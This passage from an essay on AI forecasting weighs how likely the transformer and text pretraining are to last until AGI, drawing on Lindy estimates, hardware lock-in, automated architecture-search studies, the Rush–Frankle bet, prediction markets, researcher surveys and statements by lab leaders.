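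These dates matter because the sooner AGI arrives, the less time there is to replace today's methods. By the Lindy formula, the transformer has an 82% chance of lasting to 2028, 47% to 2036 and 30% to 2047. Someone who expects AGI in two years should therefore be much more confident that it will use a transformer than someone who expects it in twenty, even if they agree about the technology.

An early arrival would also be evidence that the present recipe was good enough. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the recipe is sufficient or insufficient for powerful AI. If it is sufficient, the chance of powerful AI by 2030 is 60%. If it isn't, somebody has to find the missing method first, and the chance is 10%. Given that powerful AI does arrive by 2030, the probability that the present recipe was sufficient rises from 50% to

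$$\frac{0.5\times 0.6}{0.5\times 0.6+0.5\times 0.1}\approx 86\%.$$

The remaining 14% covers cases in which a breakthrough makes powerful AI come early. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would be one, because he thinks it would need little computation once somebody found it. A forecaster who takes that route more seriously should raise the 10%. Raising it to 30% lowers the answer from 86% to 67%.

Safety researchers preparing for powerful AI by 2030 therefore have a stronger reason to study today's language models than those preparing for the 2040s.

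### What holds the present design in place

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better. Neural networks are one of her examples. Researchers had the main ideas decades before they had suitable chips, and the graphics processors that made deep networks practical were originally built for video games.

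Transformers consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which these chips do extremely well. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, makes a similar argument on the CS224U podcast (*Podcast episode: Sasha Rush*, 2022). He thinks it would be quite a coincidence if the architecture that runs fastest on our hardware were also the smartest. He describes a loop in which companies build chips around the transformer because it works, which makes rival designs even harder to explore. He thinks this is bad for research in the long term, though it may be the fastest way to larger models in the short term.

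He also expects companies to be cautious about large training runs. They have to plan years ahead, collect the computers and build the software, so they avoid major changes even if a better architecture exists. When he compared the transformers of 2022 with the 2017 original, he found no important changes to their core structure.

The software around a design can matter as much as the chips. MiniMax, for example, returned to full attention partly because the tools for linear attention were immature. A new layer has to work with the programs that split a model across thousands of chips, store its cache and serve many users at once. Engineers have spent years adapting these programs to attention.

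The money already spent on transformers is a weaker reason to keep them than it may seem. A company can't recover that money, so it should compare only future costs and benefits. Most existing chips can also run recurrent layers and diffusion models, and developers can convert some trained transformers to a new design. Hooker's argument is therefore a strong reason to expect methods based on large matrix multiplications to last, but a weaker reason to expect full attention to last. It is weaker still for human text, since video models run on the same chips.

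### What pushes for change

Serving users costs leading companies so much that even small gains in efficiency are valuable. If half of Anthropic's quarterly compute bill of nearly $10 billion went on serving users, a design that cut this cost by 10% would save about $500 million a quarter, enough to fund many failed experiments.

This pressure favours faster generation, shorter reasoning and attention that uses less compute. It gives companies little reason to abandon human text, since the cost of serving a model doesn't depend directly on the data it was trained on.

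AI systems that do research could also cause parts to be replaced more often. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a system called ASI-Arch to search for better linear-attention layers. A language model reads the results of earlier experiments and notes from about 100 papers, then proposes a new design and writes its code. Other programs train and test the design, and another model analyses the result for the next round.

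ASI-Arch tested 1,773 designs in models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet, an established linear-attention design. The researchers tried about 150 of these with 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The best of the five beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average, while Mamba-2 beat it by 0.34. The search took about 20,000 chip-hours, which is little compute for a leading developer.

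"State of the art" here refers to small linear-attention models tested under the same conditions, not to leading language models. Across the five large versions, the average gain was 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search but only 0.29 on new ones. Gated DeltaNet, introduced as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it in the same comparison, so differences of this size may be partly noise. The five discovered models also trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed at least 40% more memory.

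The search mostly recombined known ideas. A language model classified 49% of the parts of the 105 successful designs as coming from the human literature, 45% from lessons from earlier experiments and under 7% from original ideas. The best designs relied on familiar elements such as gates and short convolutions. Xu and colleagues consider this reliance on known ideas sensible in such a specialised field. It also makes the result better evidence for faster improvement of existing designs than for a coming paradigm shift.

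*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extended the approach from architecture to preparing training data and designing training algorithms. If such searches work at full scale, they could speed up changes in several parts of the system at once.

A newer search, described in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), needed far fewer experiments. It used 16 agents based on GPT-6 Astra, which were limited to 80 research rounds in total. Each agent received a profile from a different discipline, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering, and kept private notes but shared its results. The selection rule favoured agents whose recent ideas had worked but also gave chances to those with few attempts. Two reviewers checked each proposal before any training.

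The team started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent version of Gated DeltaNet. The best design they found adds a vector to the layer's usual matrix memory. In the locker example, the matrix returns a number for the person in the query, while the new vector adds the same background information whoever that person is. The team searched using models of about 150 million parameters, then trained the best design at 1.3 billion. It beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval with the same training compute.

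The agents could change only the memory layer. People had fixed the rest of the network, the training text and the measures of success, and every candidate was trained to predict the next token. When the reward was based on language modelling alone, the improvements carried over less consistently to other tests.

Automated research is likely to speed up change most in the parts that researchers can test on small models with little compute. The search for a new objective or data source is harder to automate, because the benefits may appear only in a large, finished system. Small experiments can mislead even for layers. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew with model size.

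### A bet on the transformer

Rush has a bet with Jonathan Frankle, another AI researcher. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position" across "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing". Rush bet against this because he was impressed by an early state-space model called S4 and wanted to support the idea that a small laboratory could still find something radically new. By October 2022 he already expected to lose.

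Two forecasting sites have copied the wager, and their forecasts differ widely. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) had 13 forecasters and a probability of 72% in October 2024. By 22 November 2025, it had 19 forecasters and a probability of 98%. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the probability for *Is attention all you need?* was 56% on 17 August 2025 and 64% on 19 April 2026.

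Technical disagreement probably explains only part of the gap. In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, the price on 14 December 2025 was 97%. That question is clearer because it allowed a "no" only for a change as large as the move from recurrent networks to transformers. Some of these markets have few traders, and a bettor who is sure of the answer has little reason to lock up play money for months for a small return.

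The wager is hard to judge mainly because it does not define "Transformer-like". A Manifold user asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models and reported that they count if the experts are transformers. Rush was less sure about diffusion models built from transformer layers and said he would have to discuss them with Frankle. Hybrids such as Kimi K3 are even harder to classify, because they are transformers only in the broad sense. For closed models, a judge may have to rely on what the developers say.

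Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has a more precise rule. Attention must make up more than half of the parameters in the machinery that mixes information between positions. Linear attention counts as attention but state-space layers such as Mamba don't, although the two are closely related kinds of recurrent layer. So Kimi K3 would pass easily, and a model like Jamba, with one attention layer in eight, would probably fail. The price was 51% on 1 February 2026 and 44% three weeks later, with no obvious change in the technology to explain the drop.

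The lower price for AGI makes sense if many traders expect it to take a long time. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at only 15% on 19 April 2026, although it had hardly any trading. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* stood at 27% the same day. It asks about a much better model by the end of 2026 that either isn't a transformer or significantly fuses one with something else. A hybrid might therefore count as a change in one market but not in another.

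The wager will produce a result, which is rare. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts against which to check the accuracy of people's probabilities. The loss used to train language models can also score forecasts, and lower is better. If the transformer side wins, a forecast of 98% scores 0.03 bits and one of 64% scores 0.64 bits. If it loses, they score 5.6 and 1.5 bits. But one result can't establish whether either group is well calibrated, and a dispute over hybrids would make even that result hard to interpret.

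### What surveys of researchers measure

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, and 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Most respondents (67%) gave academia as their main affiliation, while 19% gave corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were from North America.

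The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* brought the 76% figure to a wider audience. Its headline mentions only language models, but the survey question covered all current approaches and asked only about scaling them up. The 76% may also be based on fewer than 475 answers, because respondents could choose their topics. Slightly more than 55% answered the questions about reasoning, for example.

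Whatever the exact number, the question measures whether respondents think current approaches are sufficient for AGI. Someone could doubt that and still be almost certain that AGI will contain a language model. The 24% who didn't give a sceptical answer don't necessarily believe that current approaches will last.

Another survey question is more relevant to components. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. This suggests that many researchers expected language models to need substantial symbolic components alongside them, though they may still have expected the models to remain. "Half" is also hard to define for a system in which a language model writes a program and a separate solver runs it.

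An earlier survey has the same limitation. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing whether scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field, given the resources that could exist this century. Only 17% of the main group of 327 active researchers agreed, although they had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would.

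Both surveys are also old for a fast-moving field. The first came before ChatGPT, and AAAI published the second in March 2025, when reasoning models had been available for only about six months. In the larger survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, experts predicted when machines would reach certain abilities, not how people would build them. A survey could address persistence directly by asking researchers whether the most capable system of 2030 will begin its training by predicting human text, and whether removing that stage would make the system much worse.

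### What the heads of the laboratories expect

The leaders of AI companies know about unpublished results, but they also have products to sell and investors to persuade. Their statements are most useful when they make separate claims about whether language modelling will last and whether scale will.

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, told a research conference in December 2024 that pretraining as we know it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research, this time with big computers. He expects current methods to keep improving but not to be enough. His forecast therefore counts against the view that pretraining on text is sufficient, but it is consistent with future systems using large amounts of computation.

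Hassabis expects foundation models to be a key part of AGI but probably not the whole of it. Of the four leaders, he comes closest to the view that these models will last but won't be enough on their own.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the most weight on scale. In an interview with Patel in February 2026, he stood by a hypothesis from 2017 that progress depends mainly on a few things, including computation, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training and an objective that developers can scale up. He thinks clever new methods matter much less. Text prediction is one such objective, and he considers reinforcement learning another, so his hypothesis could hold even if language modelling eventually lost its central role.

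In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. Yet he is also betting on a successor to the transformer, in the remarks that Dubach quotes. The two views are compatible if the known recipe is enough to reach AGI but a better one comes later, or if the new architecture still learns from text.

So the four disagree more about what is missing than about whether to keep large trained networks. None of these statements gives a probability that a particular part will still be in use on a particular date, which makes them hard to score later.

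Some of this vagueness may exist because paradigm shifts are, according to Genewein and colleagues, nearly impossible to predict. They expect such shifts mainly after improvements to the present paradigm have reached a ceiling. Scaling is the only one of their four routes beyond AGI for which forecasters can fit a model to past data. Genewein and colleagues also attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, so the steady historical trend is little help in predicting when the next breakthrough will come.

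A forecaster can still assign a probability to a shift without knowing what it would be. In the six-part example, this is the 10% chance of a complete break. That number is a guess, but leaving it out would be the same as setting it to zero.
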